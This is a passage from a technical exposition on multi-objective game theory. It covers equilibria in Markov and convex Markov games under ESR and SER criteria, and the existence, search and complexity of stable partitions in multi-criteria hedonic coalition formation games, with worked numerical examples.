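so both averages shrink to zero. In an ordinary game, if the frequencies in fictitious play settle down, they settle on a Nash equilibrium. Here they settle on a pair of strategies that is not one. In each round, the row player expects an average worth 10 from the action it is about to take. But it keeps switching between L and R, and its actual long-run average is (2, 2), worth 8. The limit is the equilibrium in beliefs described earlier.

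### What the learning methods assume

In all these experiments, each agent knew its own utility function exactly, which *MOMAland* reports is the usual assumption. The opponent's utility function was hidden, except in one comparison where the agents knew each other's utility functions and strategies. If an agent had to learn its user's preferences while playing, its estimate of the best response would change even if the opponent's strategy stayed the same.

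The experiments with recommendations, opponent models and announcements mainly report utilities and how often the agents chose each action, neither of which directly tests for equilibrium. A better test would calculate how much each player could gain by changing their final strategy while the others keep theirs. This is easy in a small game, and it would distinguish a nearly stable outcome, such as (L, L) in the third game, from the even mixture of L and R in the (Im)balancing act, where the row player can gain 2.

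### Games with states

So far every play has started from the same position. In a *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, the players' actions in the current state affect both their immediate rewards and the next state. The traffic controllers at neighbouring junctions play such a game, because the queues they leave in one period are the ones they start with in the next. In their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues define the version with several objectives, in which each player receives a reward vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ at every step $t$.

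A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. Future rewards usually count for less than present ones, so a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the rewards once for each step of delay. The two criteria for a player are then

$$\text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big)\Big], \qquad \text{SER:}\quad u\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big]\Big).$$

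The player judges the total from each complete run of the game under ESR, but the average total over many runs under SER.

Suppose a workshop has one machine, which starts by making chairs. At the end of any day, the owner can convert it to make tables, but never back. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and rewards are scaled so that the discounted output of the whole run sums to 1. The owner's utility is the product of the chair total and the table total, so the highest possible value is 0.25, when each total is 0.5.

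An SER owner can reach 0.25 with a policy that looks only at the machine's current setting. If the owner keeps the machine on chairs with probability $p$ each day, the average chair total is

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9p},$$

which is exactly 0.5 at $p = 8/9$. In some runs the owner converts too early and in others too late, but the average over many runs is balanced.

An ESR owner can't offset one run against another. Without keeping track of the chairs made so far, the owner's best policy is to convert with a probability of about 0.16 each day, which gives an expected utility of only about 0.185. An owner who does keep track can convert after exactly seven days, which gives totals of about 0.52 and 0.48 and a utility of about 0.249 in every run.

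In general, let $\mathbf{C}_t$ be the discounted reward collected before step $t$, and let $\mathbf{G}_t$ be the reward still to come, discounted back to step $t$. The final utility is

$$u(\mathbf{C}_t + \gamma^t \mathbf{G}_t).$$

If $u$ is linear, this splits into two terms, and the one for past rewards is a constant that doesn't affect the best choice. If $u$ is non-linear, the value of another table depends on how many chairs there already are. The state must therefore include $\mathbf{C}_t$, along with the number of steps so far, which determines how much future rewards count. With several players, it must include everyone's totals, because another player's next move may depend on what that player has already collected.

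### Which games with states have an equilibrium?

A game that lasts a fixed number of steps can be treated as a large one-shot game in which each player chooses a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. If the original game has finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many plans, so the earlier existence results carry over, both for ESR and for SER with continuous quasiconcave utility functions.

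Under ESR, endless games with discounting also have at least an approximate equilibrium if rewards are bounded and the utility functions are continuous. Cutting such a game off after many steps hardly changes anyone's utility, so if the players follow an equilibrium of the shortened game, each could gain very little in the endless one by changing strategy alone.

These plans can be enormous, so researchers usually look for an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Such policies raise a new problem because the average totals are not linear in a policy's probabilities. In the workshop, always converting at the end of the first day gives a chair total of 0.1, and never converting gives 1. The midpoint of those totals is 0.55, but converting with probability 1/2 each day gives about 0.18.

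The remedy is to describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how much of the discounted time player $i$ spends taking each action in each state:

$$d_i(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_{i,t} = a).$$

When the other players' policies are fixed, a player's average reward vector is linear in the player's occupancy measure $d_i$. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) recalls two standard facts for games with a fixed number of steps: the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, and we can recover a policy from its occupancy measure by dividing the time spent on an action in a state by the total time spent in that state. Both facts also hold for discounted games that never end. In the workshop, a policy that keeps the machine on chairs with a probability of about 0.91 each day gives a chair total of 0.55.

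Gemp and colleagues used this description to define *convex Markov games* in *Convex Markov Games* (2024). In these games, a player's utility can be any continuous function that is concave in the player's own occupancy measure, not just a sum of rewards. For example, it can reward visiting all states equally often. A function is *concave* if its value at a mixture is at least the weighted average of its values at the parts, and every concave function is also quasiconcave. A vector game under SER fits this definition if every utility function is continuous and concave, because the average vector is linear in the occupancy measure.

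*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) gives a new proof that these games have Nash equilibria, and broadens the definition to let the players' occupancy measures interact directly. For vector rewards, the abstract economies described earlier suggest a short argument. Each player chooses an occupancy measure. The other players affect how the state changes and therefore which measures are possible, but the possible measures always form a convex set. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, players spend some time in every state, so their policies vary continuously with their occupancy measures. The set of possible measures then varies continuously too, and an equilibrium exists. The argument requires the utility functions only to be continuous and quasiconcave.

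In these games, a *pure strategy* is a single policy, even one that chooses actions at random, and a *mixed strategy* is a lottery over policies. A player who draws a policy once and keeps it is therefore using the equivalent of a hierarchical strategy. The workshop partners' game shows why some condition on the utility functions is necessary. If they repeat the (Im)balancing act forever, there is only one state, so a policy that depends only on the state is an ordinary mixed strategy of the single-round game. Discounting only rescales the average payoff vector, so the repeated game still has no equilibrium in such policies.

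In a *constrained Markov game*, players also have limits on their average totals, such as a cap on pollution. Each limit is linear in the player's occupancy measure, so the permitted measures still form a convex set, but that set can shrink suddenly when another player changes policy, as in the one-state game between the company and the hacker. Strict feasibility here means that each player always has some policy that meets the limits with room to spare. This condition again prevents the sudden shrinking, so the argument from abstract economies works.

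An existence proof doesn't give the players a way to find an equilibrium. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) addresses this problem for two players with directly opposed interests. It seeks an *approximate* equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a chosen amount $\epsilon$ by changing policy. The earlier learning experiments didn't measure these possible gains. The (Im)balancing act also becomes a zero-sum game if we rescale the utilities, but it falls outside the class studied in the paper because the row player's utility is convex. For every pair of mixed strategies in that game, at least one partner can gain 2/3 or more by switching, so no learning method could reach an approximate equilibrium with $\epsilon$ below 2/3.

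## Stable coalitions: from one shared score to several criteria

So far, the players could choose only their own actions. In *coalition formation*, agents choose whom to work with, and an outcome is a division of the agents into coalitions. A stable division always exists if each coalition gives all its members the same score. With two criteria instead of one score, there may be no stable division even if every agent has a linear utility function, which was enough to guarantee a Nash equilibrium in a normal-form game.

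### What makes a division stable

A *coalition* is any non-empty group of agents, and an agent who works alone is a coalition of one. A *partition* puts every agent into exactly one coalition. A game is *hedonic* if agents care only about who is in their own coalition, not about how everyone else is grouped.

Ayumi Igarashi and Diederik Roijers studied a version with vectors in 2017, the *multi-criteria coalition formation game*. Rădulescu and colleagues describe it as a triple $(N, \mathbf{q}, \mathcal{U})$:

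- $N$ is a finite set of agents.
- $\mathbf{q}$ assigns to each coalition $S$ a quality vector $\mathbf{q}(S)$, with one number per criterion, which every member of $S$ receives.
- $\mathcal{U}$ contains a utility function $u_i$ for each agent $i$.

The members of a coalition make a binding agreement to work together, and the quality vector describes what they achieve. Agents don't randomise over coalitions here. If the quality vectors are averages of uncertain results, the choice between ESR and SER could matter, but only if utility is nonlinear.

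Let $\psi(i)$ be the coalition that contains agent $i$ in the partition $\psi$. A coalition $S$ *blocks* $\psi$ if all its members would be strictly better off in $S$:

$$u_i(\mathbf{q}(S)) > u_i(\mathbf{q}(\psi(i))) \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

A partition is *core stable* if no coalition blocks it. It is *Nash stable* if no agent would rather move to another coalition in the partition or work alone. It is *individually stable* if no agent can make such a move with the consent of everyone in the coalition they join. Members consent if the newcomer does not make them worse off.

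*Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (2010) points out that every Nash stable partition is individually stable, since consent doesn't matter if no agent wants to move. Rădulescu and colleagues describe core stability as the strongest of the three conditions, followed by Nash stability. But a partition can be core stable without being Nash stable, and vice versa.

Suppose agent 1 gets 0 alone, agent 2 gets 2 alone, and each gets 1 if they work together. Working apart is core stable because agent 2 would lose by joining agent 1, but it is not Nash stable because agent 1 would gain by joining agent 2. Working together is not Nash stable either, because agent 2 would gain by leaving. This game therefore has no Nash stable partition, even though each coalition gives all its members the same score.

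*Lecture 10. Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* gives an example of the opposite case. Three agents all prefer working in a pair to working as a group of three, and prefer the group of three to working alone. The group of three is Nash stable, because an agent who left would be alone. But it isn't core stable, because any two agents would prefer to leave together. The agents also disagree about which pair is best, in a way that leaves no partition core stable.

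### One score for everyone

Suppose each coalition $S$ has a single score $f(S)$, which all its members receive. The following procedure finds a core-stable partition:

1. Form the coalition with the highest score.
2. Remove its members.
3. Repeat with the agents who remain.

No coalition $S$ can block the result. When the procedure placed the first member of $S$, every member of $S$ was still available, so $S$ could have formed. The procedure chose a coalition with a score at least as high, so that first member would not gain by moving to $S$.

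The same partition is individually stable if we break ties in favour of larger coalitions. Suppose agent $i$ wants to join a coalition $T$. If $T$ formed before $i$ was placed, the procedure could have formed $T \cup \{i\}$ but chose $T$, so $T \cup \{i\}$ has a lower score and the members of $T$ refuse. If $T$ formed later, $T \cup \{i\}$ was available when $i$ was placed, so its score is no higher than that of $i$'s present coalition and $i$ would not gain by moving. Likewise, $i$ does not gain by working alone.

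Ties need this care because a core-stable partition may not be individually stable. If agents 1 and 2 score 5 with or without agent 3, and agent 3 scores 0 alone, the partition that leaves agent 3 out is core stable. But it is not individually stable, because agent 3 would gain by joining and the others would lose nothing.

*Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) attributes the core guarantee to Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer. Their condition, the *common ranking property*, requires a single function $f$ that ranks coalitions in the same order as every agent who belongs to them. Woeginger writes only that if an agent in both $S$ and $T$ likes $T$ at least as much as $S$, then $f(S) \leq f(T)$. A constant $f$ would meet that requirement in every game, so the converse must also hold. If $f(S) \leq f(T)$, every agent in both coalitions must like $T$ at least as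 much as $S$.

The proof also works under a weaker condition, that every group of agents contains a coalition whose members all like it at least as much as any other they could form within the group. Suryapratim Banerjee, Hideo Konishi and Tayfun Sönmez called this the *top-coalition property*. Agents may disagree about less attractive coalitions because the procedure requires agreement only on the coalition it forms next.

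Even with a single score, the *strict core* can be empty. A partition is in the strict core if no coalition could make one of its members better off without making another worse off. Suppose the coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3} each have a score of 5, and every other coalition has a score of 0. Whichever partner agent 1 chooses, the agent left out would gain by taking that partner's place, and agent 1 would be no worse off. The strict core is therefore empty, although both partitions with a pair scoring 5 are core stable.

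It is also not always possible for everyone to be in their favourite coalition. *Hedonic Expertise Games* (2020) makes this point for games where coalitions have a limited size, all members receive the same score, and a new member never lowers it. Existing members of these coalitions always accept a newcomer if there is room, so a partition is Nash stable exactly when it is individually stable. Nash stability failed in the two-agent game because agent 1 would have lowered agent 2's score.

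### Three agents and two criteria

Suppose three researchers, agents 1 to 3, are looking for partners to write a paper, and each possible team has scores for originality and rigour. Agent 1 gives originality a weight of 0.55, agent 2 gives it 0.45 and agent 3 gives it 0.5. Each agent puts the remaining weight on rigour. The table gives each team's quality vector and how much each member values it.

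| Coalition | Quality vector | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | (15, 4) | 10.05 | 8.95 | – |
| **1 and 3** | (10, 10) | 10 | – | 10 |
| **2 and 3** | (9, 9) | – | 9 | 9 |
| **Anyone alone** | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All three** | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Agent 1's favourite partner is agent 2, agent 2's is agent 3, and agent 3's is agent 1. Three agents can form only five partitions, and none of them is stable:

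| Partition | What happens next |
|---|---|
| **1 and 2 together, 3 alone** | Agent 2 joins agent 3: 2 goes from 8.95 to 9, and 3 from 0 to 9 |
| **2 and 3 together, 1 alone** | Agent 3 joins agent 1: 3 goes from 9 to 10, and 1 from 0 to 10 |
| **1 and 3 together, 2 alone** | Agent 1 joins agent 2: 1 goes from 10 to 10.05, and 2 from 0 to 8.95 |
| **Everyone alone** | Any two agents form a pair, and both gain |
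| **All three together** | Any agent leaves to work alone, going from −1 to 0 |

Each move breaks core stability because everyone in the new coalition gains. It also breaks individual stability because only one agent moves, and any agent it joins accepts it. Since no partition is individually stable, none is Nash stable either. Rădulescu and colleagues note that contract negotiations in such a game could go on forever, with agents switching coalitions before anyone signs.

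The example has the same rankings as a three-player game that Woeginger uses to show that a core-stable partition may not exist. Woeginger's game consists only of rankings, with no numbers or criteria.

The greedy procedure fails at its first step because no coalition here is the favourite of all its members, as the highest-scoring coalition would be with a single score. If agents 1 and 2 could produce only (9.5, 4), agents 1 and 3 would form a better pair than either alternative on both criteria. They would then choose each other whatever their weights, and agent 2 would work alone.

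Stability also returns if all three agents weight the two criteria equally. Agents 1 and 2 then each value their pair at 9.5, agents 1 and 3 value theirs at 10, and agents 2 and 3 value theirs at 9. The procedure pairs agents 1 and 3 and leaves agent 2 alone. Neither member of the pair would gain by switching to agent 2, and agent 2 would be worse off joining them both, so this partition is core stable and Nash stable.

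### How close can the weights be?

Igarashi and Roijers proved that a game can lack a stable partition even when its agents weight the criteria almost identically. As Rădulescu and colleagues report the result, for any number of agents $n$ and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is a game with two criteria and linear utility in which no two agents' weights on a criterion differ by more than $\varepsilon$, yet no partition is core stable or individually stable.

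We can prove this for three agents by adapting the example. Let agents 1, 2 and 3 put weights of $1/2 + \eta$, $1/2 - \eta$ and $1/2$ on originality, for any small positive $\eta$, and change the quality vector of agents 1 and 2 to

$$\left(9.5 + \frac{0.275}{\eta},\; 9.5 - \frac{0.275}{\eta}\right).$$

Agent 1 still values this pair at 10.05 and agent 2 at 8.95, so the cycle is unchanged. With $\eta = 0.05$, the vector is (15, 4). With $\eta = 0.005$, the weights differ by at most 0.01 and the vector is (64.5, −45.5).

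The proof extends to more agents if every coalition in which an additional agent works with anyone else receives (−1, −1). The additional agents then prefer to work alone, and the original three keep switching partners.

Rădulescu and colleagues state the theorem for any positive $n$, but it is correct only for three or more agents. A single agent has only one possible partition, which is therefore stable. With two agents, working together is stable unless one of them strictly prefers to be alone. In that case, working apart is both core stable and individually stable, because that agent will refuse to join the other.

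The order of choices in the theorem also matters. We first decide how close the weights must be and then choose quality vectors that prevent stability under those weights. If we fix the quality vectors first, making the weights closer often restores stability.

In the original example, suppose agents 1 and 2 put weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on originality. Each values their pair at $4 + 11w$, using their own weight. Agent 1 prefers agent 2 to agent 3 only if $w_1$ is above 6/11, and agent 2 prefers agent 3 to agent 1 only if $w_2$ is below 5/11. Agent 3 prefers agent 1 whatever its weights, because (10, 10) is better than (9, 9) on both criteria. The cycle can therefore occur only if $w_1$ exceeds $w_2$ by more than 1/11, or about 0.09. In the example the difference is 0.1, so slightly closer weights could have prevented the cycle.

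In general, suppose that at some weight $w$, no two coalitions that share a member have the same score. There are finitely many coalitions, so the smallest gap between such scores is positive. If all the agents' weights are close enough to $w$, every agent ranks their coalitions as an agent with weight $w$ would, and the greedy procedure finds a stable partition.

The condition about ties is necessary. Keep the values for working alone and for all three together, and suppose the pairs have these quality vectors:

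- (11, 9) for agents 1 and 2,
- (10, 10) for agents 1 and 3,
- (9, 11) for agents 2 and 3.

With equal weights, all three pairs are worth 10, so any pair is stable with the third agent left alone. If agents 1 and 3 put slightly more weight on the first criterion and agent 2 puts slightly more on the second, then agent 1 prefers agent 2, agent 2 prefers agent 3, and agent 3 prefers agent 1. The cycle returns no matter how small the difference in weights is, even though the quality vectors haven't changed.

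Such a small difference limits how much agents gain by switching partners. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49 on the first criterion, the gain is at most 0.04, so a small penalty for switching would stop the cycle.

More generally, let $D(S)$ be the first entry of $\mathbf{q}(S)$ minus the second, and suppose all the agents' weights on the first criterion are within $\delta$ of some weight $w$. Use the greedy procedure as if everyone had weight $w$. If a coalition $S$ blocks the result, consider its member $i$ who was placed first. At weight $w$, $S$ is no better than $\psi(i)$, so $i$'s gain can come only from the difference in weights:

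$$u_i(\mathbf{q}(S)) - u_i(\mathbf{q}(\psi(i))) \leq \delta\, |D(S) - D(\psi(i))|.$$

If the quality vectors stay within fixed limits, this gain shrinks to zero as the weights converge. The proof of the theorem avoids this by making the vector of agents 1 and 2 more extreme as their weights get closer. Agents with nearly equal weights can therefore disagree substantially about coalitions only if the coalitions' quality vectors differ greatly.

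### Are the vectors to blame?

Replacing a single score with several criteria assigns more numbers to each coalition, and it may also make members disagree about what their coalition is worth. Rădulescu and colleagues attribute the failure to this disagreement. We can test their explanation by making each change separately.

If all the agents have the same utility function $u$, every coalition has the single score $u(\mathbf{q}(S))$. The greedy procedure then works with any number of criteria, even if $u$ is non-linear or discontinuous.

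Now suppose there is only one criterion, but the utility functions differ. If everyone wants more of it, they all rank coalitions in the same order and stability is again guaranteed, but this is no longer true if some agents want less. Suppose the criterion is pace of work, and agent 1 likes to work slowly while the others like to work fast. The pace is 1 for agents 1 and 2, 2 for agents 2 and 3, and 3 for agents 1 and 3. Among these pairs, agent 1 prefers to work with agent 2, agent 2 with agent 3, and agent 3 with agent 1. If the pace is 10 for agent 1 alone, 0 for agent 2 or agent 3 alone, and 20 for all three together, every partition breaks up as before.

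| | Same utility function for all | Different utility functions |
|---|---|---|
| **One criterion, and everyone wants more** | Stable partition guaranteed | Stable partition guaranteed |
| **One criterion, and some may want less** | Stable partition guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| **Several criteria** | Stable partition guaranteed | Not guaranteed, even with linear utility |

Agents can also disagree because they care about who the other members are rather than about any quality of the whole coalition. In a game that Woeginger describes, five people sit around a table. Each values the neighbour on their left at 2, the neighbour on their right at 1 and everyone else at −4, and values a coalition at the sum of these numbers. Any coalition of three or more has a member who would rather be alone, so a stable partition could contain only pairs of neighbours and single people. With five people,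 at least one is alone. If a neighbour is also alone, both would prefer to pair up. Otherwise, the neighbour on the right has a partner they value at 1 and would prefer to pair with the single person, whom they value at 2. No partition is therefore core stable.

Members of a coalition can value it differently even when the two agents in every pair value each other equally. In *Fractional Hedonic Games*, Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2018) study agents who value a coalition at the average value they put on its members, counting themselves as 0. Suppose friends value each other at 1, other pairs value each other at 0, and agent 2 is friends with both agent 1 and agent 3, who aren't friends with each other. When all three are together, agent 2 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/3 each. Aziz and colleagues construct a game of this kind with 40 players and no core-stable partition. Brandl, Brandt and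 Strobel show that fractional hedonic games may also have no Nash stable or individually stable partition.

A similar conflict arises when a coalition has to divide its score, as it would money. Suppose any two of three agents can earn 10 together, all three can also earn 10, and an agent alone earns nothing. If every member received the full 10, any pair would be stable. But if the pair has to divide the 10, at least one partner gets less than 10, and the agent left out can offer that partner a better deal. No division of 10 gives every pair at least 10 between them, so some pair can always do better on its own.

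*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) considers divisions of this kind among AI agents that combine their skills for a task. It points out that choosing the best team for one task does not make a system of teams stable, since agents or the companies that operate them may prefer to leave. A classical theorem guarantees a stable division in *convex* games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one within it, but the paper doesn't claim that its games are convex. It considers stability immediate only when the agents' skills do not overlap at all and a team is worth exactly the sum of what its members are worth alone, because cooperation then produces no gain to divide.

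### How much disagreement can a vector contain?

Sharing a quality vector doesn't force agents to agree about anything if the vector has enough entries. Take any hedonic game with $n$ agents, and let $v_i(S)$ be the value that agent $i$ puts on coalition $S$. Give the coalition the vector

$$\mathbf{q}(S) = (v_1(S), \ldots, v_n(S)),$$

with 0 for agents outside $S$, and let agent $i$ put a weight of 1 on entry $i$ and 0 on the others. All members receive the same vector and have linear utility, but the game is exactly the original one. With as many criteria as agents, a multi-criteria game can therefore contain any disagreement that a hedonic game can.

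With only two criteria, linear utility restricts disagreement more. As an agent's weight on one criterion moves from 0 to 1, any two coalitions with different quality vectors swap order at most once. Three coalitions without ties have six possible rankings, but agents with different weights can produce at most four of them. So if six agents belong to the same three coalitions and each ranks them differently, no two-criterion quality vectors can represent their preferences. The three researchers show that the remaining disagreement is still enough to prevent stability.

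With non-linear utility, two criteria are enough to represent any hedonic game. Number the coalitions and give coalition $k$ the vector $(k, -k)$. No vector is better than another on both criteria, so wanting more of each doesn't determine how an agent ranks them. For agent $i$, draw a curve $\varphi_i$ through the values that the agent puts on the numbered coalitions, joining the points with straight lines, and define

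$$u_i(\mathbf{q}) = M(q_1 + q_2) + \varphi_i(q_1).$$

The first term is zero for every coalition, so the agent gets the intended value. If $M$ is larger than the steepest slope of the curve, the function increases in both criteria. Continuous, increasing utility functions can therefore produce any combination of rankings, including those that lead to cycles.

### When disagreement does no harm

Instability here requires disagreement, but agents can disagree and still have a stable partition. Aziz and colleagues imagine bakers and millers choosing where to set up business. Bakers want a high share of millers in their neighbourhood, so that flour is cheap, and millers want a high share of bakers. The two groups' interests are directly opposed, yet putting everyone in one neighbourhood is always core stable. A new neighbourhood with both trades can't have a higher share of bakers and a higher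 share of millers than the old one, because the shares sum to 1. In a neighbourhood with only one trade, everyone would lack trading partners.

One-sided friendship need not cause instability either. Woeginger discusses players who want to be with as many of their friends as possible and, between coalitions with equally many friends, prefer the one with fewer other people. A core-stable partition always exists in these games, and one way to find it is to group players who can reach each other in both directions through chains of friendship.

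Restricting who can work together can also break a cycle. Igarashi and Elkind (2016), in *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication*, study games where a coalition can form only if its members are connected, directly or through one another, in a communication network. If the network has no loops, an individually stable partition always exists, whatever the agents' preferences. Suppose the agents in the original example keep the same weights and quality vectors, but agents 1 and 3 can communicate only through agent 2. Agents 1 and 3 can no longer work as a pair, so agents 2 and 3 stay together and agent 1 works alone. Agent 2 has their favourite partner, and agent 3 can't leave for agent 1.

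### Why linear utility was harmless for Nash equilibrium

Nash's theorem allows each player to have different payoffs, so it still applies when players with linear utility weigh the objectives differently. But the proof of the single-score guarantee for coalitions doesn't apply in that case, because it requires all members of a coalition to receive the same score.

Nash's theorem also allows players to randomise, while a partition must put every agent in one definite coalition. The example becomes an ordinary game if each researcher chooses one of three rooms without seeing the others' choices, and those in the same room form a coalition. Nash stable partitions correspond to equilibria in which nobody randomises. The example has no Nash stable partition, so the game has no such equilibrium.

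It does have a mixed equilibrium, as Nash's theorem guarantees. If the other two researchers choose each room with probability 1/3, all three rooms are equally good, so choosing at random is a best response. Agent 1 then works with agent 2 alone with probability 2/9, with agent 3 alone with probability 2/9, and with both with probability 1/9. The expected utility is

$$\tfrac{2}{9}(10.05) + \tfrac{2}{9}(10) - \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 4.34.$$

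The others get about 3.88 and 4.11, less than half of what any pair would give its members. This is an equilibrium only while the researchers have to choose without seeing each other, because once they see who is in each room, at least one of them will want to move.

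## Finding stable coalitions when none is guaranteed

A coalition game may have a stable partition even if no theorem guarantees one. In 2017, Igarashi and Roijers proposed *local stability search*, a way to look for one in multi-criteria games. Agents move one at a time to coalitions that accept them. If the moves stop, the partition is individually stable, but they may never stop.

### Local stability search

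The greedy procedure needs a score for every coalition. Igarashi and Roijers consider this unrealistic when agents have different preferences, because some may not want to reveal how they value coalitions and others may be unable to put a number on it. In their model, everyone knows the quality vectors but each agent's utility function is private. An organiser can only ask an agent which of two coalitions it prefers. The search works like this:

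1. Start from any partition.
2. Pick an agent and ask it to compare its coalition with working alone and with each coalition it could join.
3. Ask the members of the coalitions it prefers whether they would accept it.
4. Move the agent to the best option open to it.
5. Repeat until no agent can make such a move.

In their experiments, Igarashi and Roijers found individually stable partitions after only a small number of comparisons.

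An example with ten agents in five pairs suggests why so few answers are needed. Each agent compares its pair with the other four pairs and with working alone, which makes 50 comparisons. Each agent may also have to say whether it would accept each of the eight agents outside its pair, which adds at most 80 answers. So checking the partition takes at most 130 answers, although ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions.

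If utility is linear, one answer can also make other questions unnecessary. Suppose the first of the three researchers prefers a team with quality (15, 4) to one with (10, 10). That researcher's weight on originality must be above 6/11, so the researcher must also prefer (15, 4) to (9, 9).

With two criteria, this can save a lot of questions. If there are ten agents, each belongs to 512 possible coalitions, which form 130,816 pairs. An agent's preference between the two coalitions in a pair switches at no more than one weight. An organiser who always asks about the pair whose switching weight is in the middle of those still possible can learn an agent's whole ranking in 17 questions. If the agent could rank the coalitions in any order, even the best method might need almost 3,900 questions.

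### Why the moves can go in circles

The three researchers have no stable partition, so for them the search never ends. It can also run forever when a stable partition exists. Fanelli, Gourvès and colleagues, in *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs*, give an example in which agent 1 wants to be with agent 2, agent 2 with agent 3, and agent 3 with agent 1. It becomes a multi-criteria game with these quality vectors:

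| Coalition | Quality vector |
|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | (1, 0, 0) |
| **2 and 3** | (0, 1, 0) |
| **1 and 3** | (0, 0, 1) |
| **All three** | (1, 1, 1) |
| **Anyone alone** | (0, 0, 0) |

Let agent 1 put a weight of 0.8 on the first criterion, agent 2 on the second and agent 3 on the third, with 0.1 on each of the others. A coalition of all three is then worth 1 to each agent, and they all prefer it to any other. But if agents 1 and 3 start as a pair, agent 1 values that pair at 0.1 and leaves to form a pair with agent 2, which it values at 0.8. Agent 2 values this new pair at 0.1 and leaves for agent 3, who then leaves for agent 1, forming the original pair again.

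Whether the search keeps cycling depends on the order in which agents move. At every point in the cycle, the lone agent could join the other two, and both would accept. If the organiser chooses at random between the two agents who can move, the search ends after two moves on average. The greedy procedure would have formed the group of three immediately.

If each coalition has a single score, the search always ends, whatever order the agents move in. We can see this by listing all the agents' scores from highest to lowest. When an agent moves, its new coalition has a higher score than its old one, and the members who accept it lose nothing. Only the agents left behind can lose, and their old score was below the mover's new one. The first score in the list to change therefore goes up, so no partition can occur twice. Agents who value the same coalition differently have no common list of this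 kind.

A different total can sometimes replace the list. Suppose any two agents value each other equally, and each agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on its partners. When an agent moves, its old partners together lose what it gave up, and its new partners together gain what it receives. Total utility rises by twice the mover's gain, so the moves must end. However, Fanelli and colleagues cite a result by Gairing and Savani that makes it unlikely that the number of moves always stays manageable as games grow.

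### Which networks make the moves end

Fanelli and colleagues study when moves end in games where a coalition's members must be connected in a communication network. If an agent's departure disconnects its old coalition, the remaining members split into connected groups. The table shows when the moves must end, whatever the starting partition and the order of moves. A path is a line of agents, a star has one central agent linked to all the others, and a tree is any connected network without loops.

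| Network | Any preferences | No agent prefers to be alone | Extra members never make a coalition worse | Agents value only their neighbours, never negatively, and add up the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loop** | No | No | No | No |
| **Tree** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Path** | No | Only from three coalitions or fewer | Yes | Yes |
| **Star** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In most of the failures, a stable partition exists but the search doesn't find it. An individually stable partition exists in every case except a network with a loop and unrestricted preferences. For example, if no agent prefers to be alone, putting everyone together is stable. For trees, Igarashi and Elkind prove that some partition is both core stable and individually stable, and they give a fast algorithm for finding an individually stable one.

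The star is the easiest case to understand. Every coalition of two or more agents includes the central agent, so the others can only join the centre or be alone, and they never prefer to be alone. The centre accepts newcomers only if it loses nothing and moves only if it gains, so its utility never falls. Since its coalition can also only grow between its own moves, the process ends.

Suppose the agents are on a path and extra members never make a coalition worse. If an agent at the right end of its coalition moves to the next coalition on the right, it can't return until the agent at the far end of that coalition also moves right. The same applies to that agent, and so on along the path, until an agent would have to move beyond the last coalition. That move is impossible, so the agents can't complete a cycle.

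These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When the three researchers are on a path with researcher 2 in the middle, their preferences fit none of the restricted types in the table, because each would rather be alone than in the group of three. Yet the moves always reach their stable partition within three steps.

### The complexity of core stability

Checking individual stability is quick because only single agents move. Core stability is harder to check because any group might leave together. Twenty agents can form more than a million coalitions and about 52 trillion partitions.

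Woeginger writes the existence question with two quantifiers:

$$\exists\, \Pi \;\; \forall\, S: \; S \text{ does not block } \Pi.$$

The question is whether there is a partition $\Pi$ that no coalition $S$ blocks. When the answer to a problem in the class NP is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check quickly, like a completed sudoku. Here the solution would be a partition, but checking it may require another long search through the coalitions. Problems that ask whether there is something that passes every test belong to a larger class, $\Sigma_2^p$, if each test is quick.

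Woeginger proved that the core question is among the hardest in this class even for *additive* games, in which each agent assigns a value to every other agent and adds up the values of its partners. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (Peters, 2015) shows that the question is just as hard when any two agents value each other equally and each cares about at most ten others.

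The result also applies to a simple kind of vector game. Suppose each agent contributes a fixed vector, and a coalition's quality is the sum of its members' vectors. Suppose also that there are as many criteria as agents, and agent $i$ cares only about criterion $i$. If entry $i$ of agent $j$'s vector is the value that $i$ puts on $j$, this is an additive game. The core question is therefore just as hard for vector games when the number of criteria can grow with the number of agents. This argument doesn't cover games with only two criteria.

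Software for NP problems has improved greatly, and Peters expects it to handle many practical questions about Nash stability. He expects that questions about the core would require calling such software exponentially many times, which is a practical reason to settle for individual stability in large systems. Deciding whether an individually stable partition exists is NP-complete in additive games. However, *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that in random additive games, individually stable partitions exist and are easy to find, while Nash stable ones are very unlikely to exist.

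The difficulty also depends on how the agents describe their preferences. If each agent lists every coalition it likes at least as much as being alone, only listed coalitions can block, so checking a partition is quick, though the lists may be very long. Woeginger reports Ballester's proof that deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete when preferences are given this way.

A stable partition can be hard to find even when one is guaranteed to exist. Suppose agents want as few enemies as possible in their coalition and, after that, as many friends as possible. We can give a coalition a score equal to its size if all its members are mutual friends, and 0 otherwise. The greedy procedure then gives a core-stable partition, but its first step is to find the largest group of mutual friends, which is NP-hard.

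### Agreement on the best partitions

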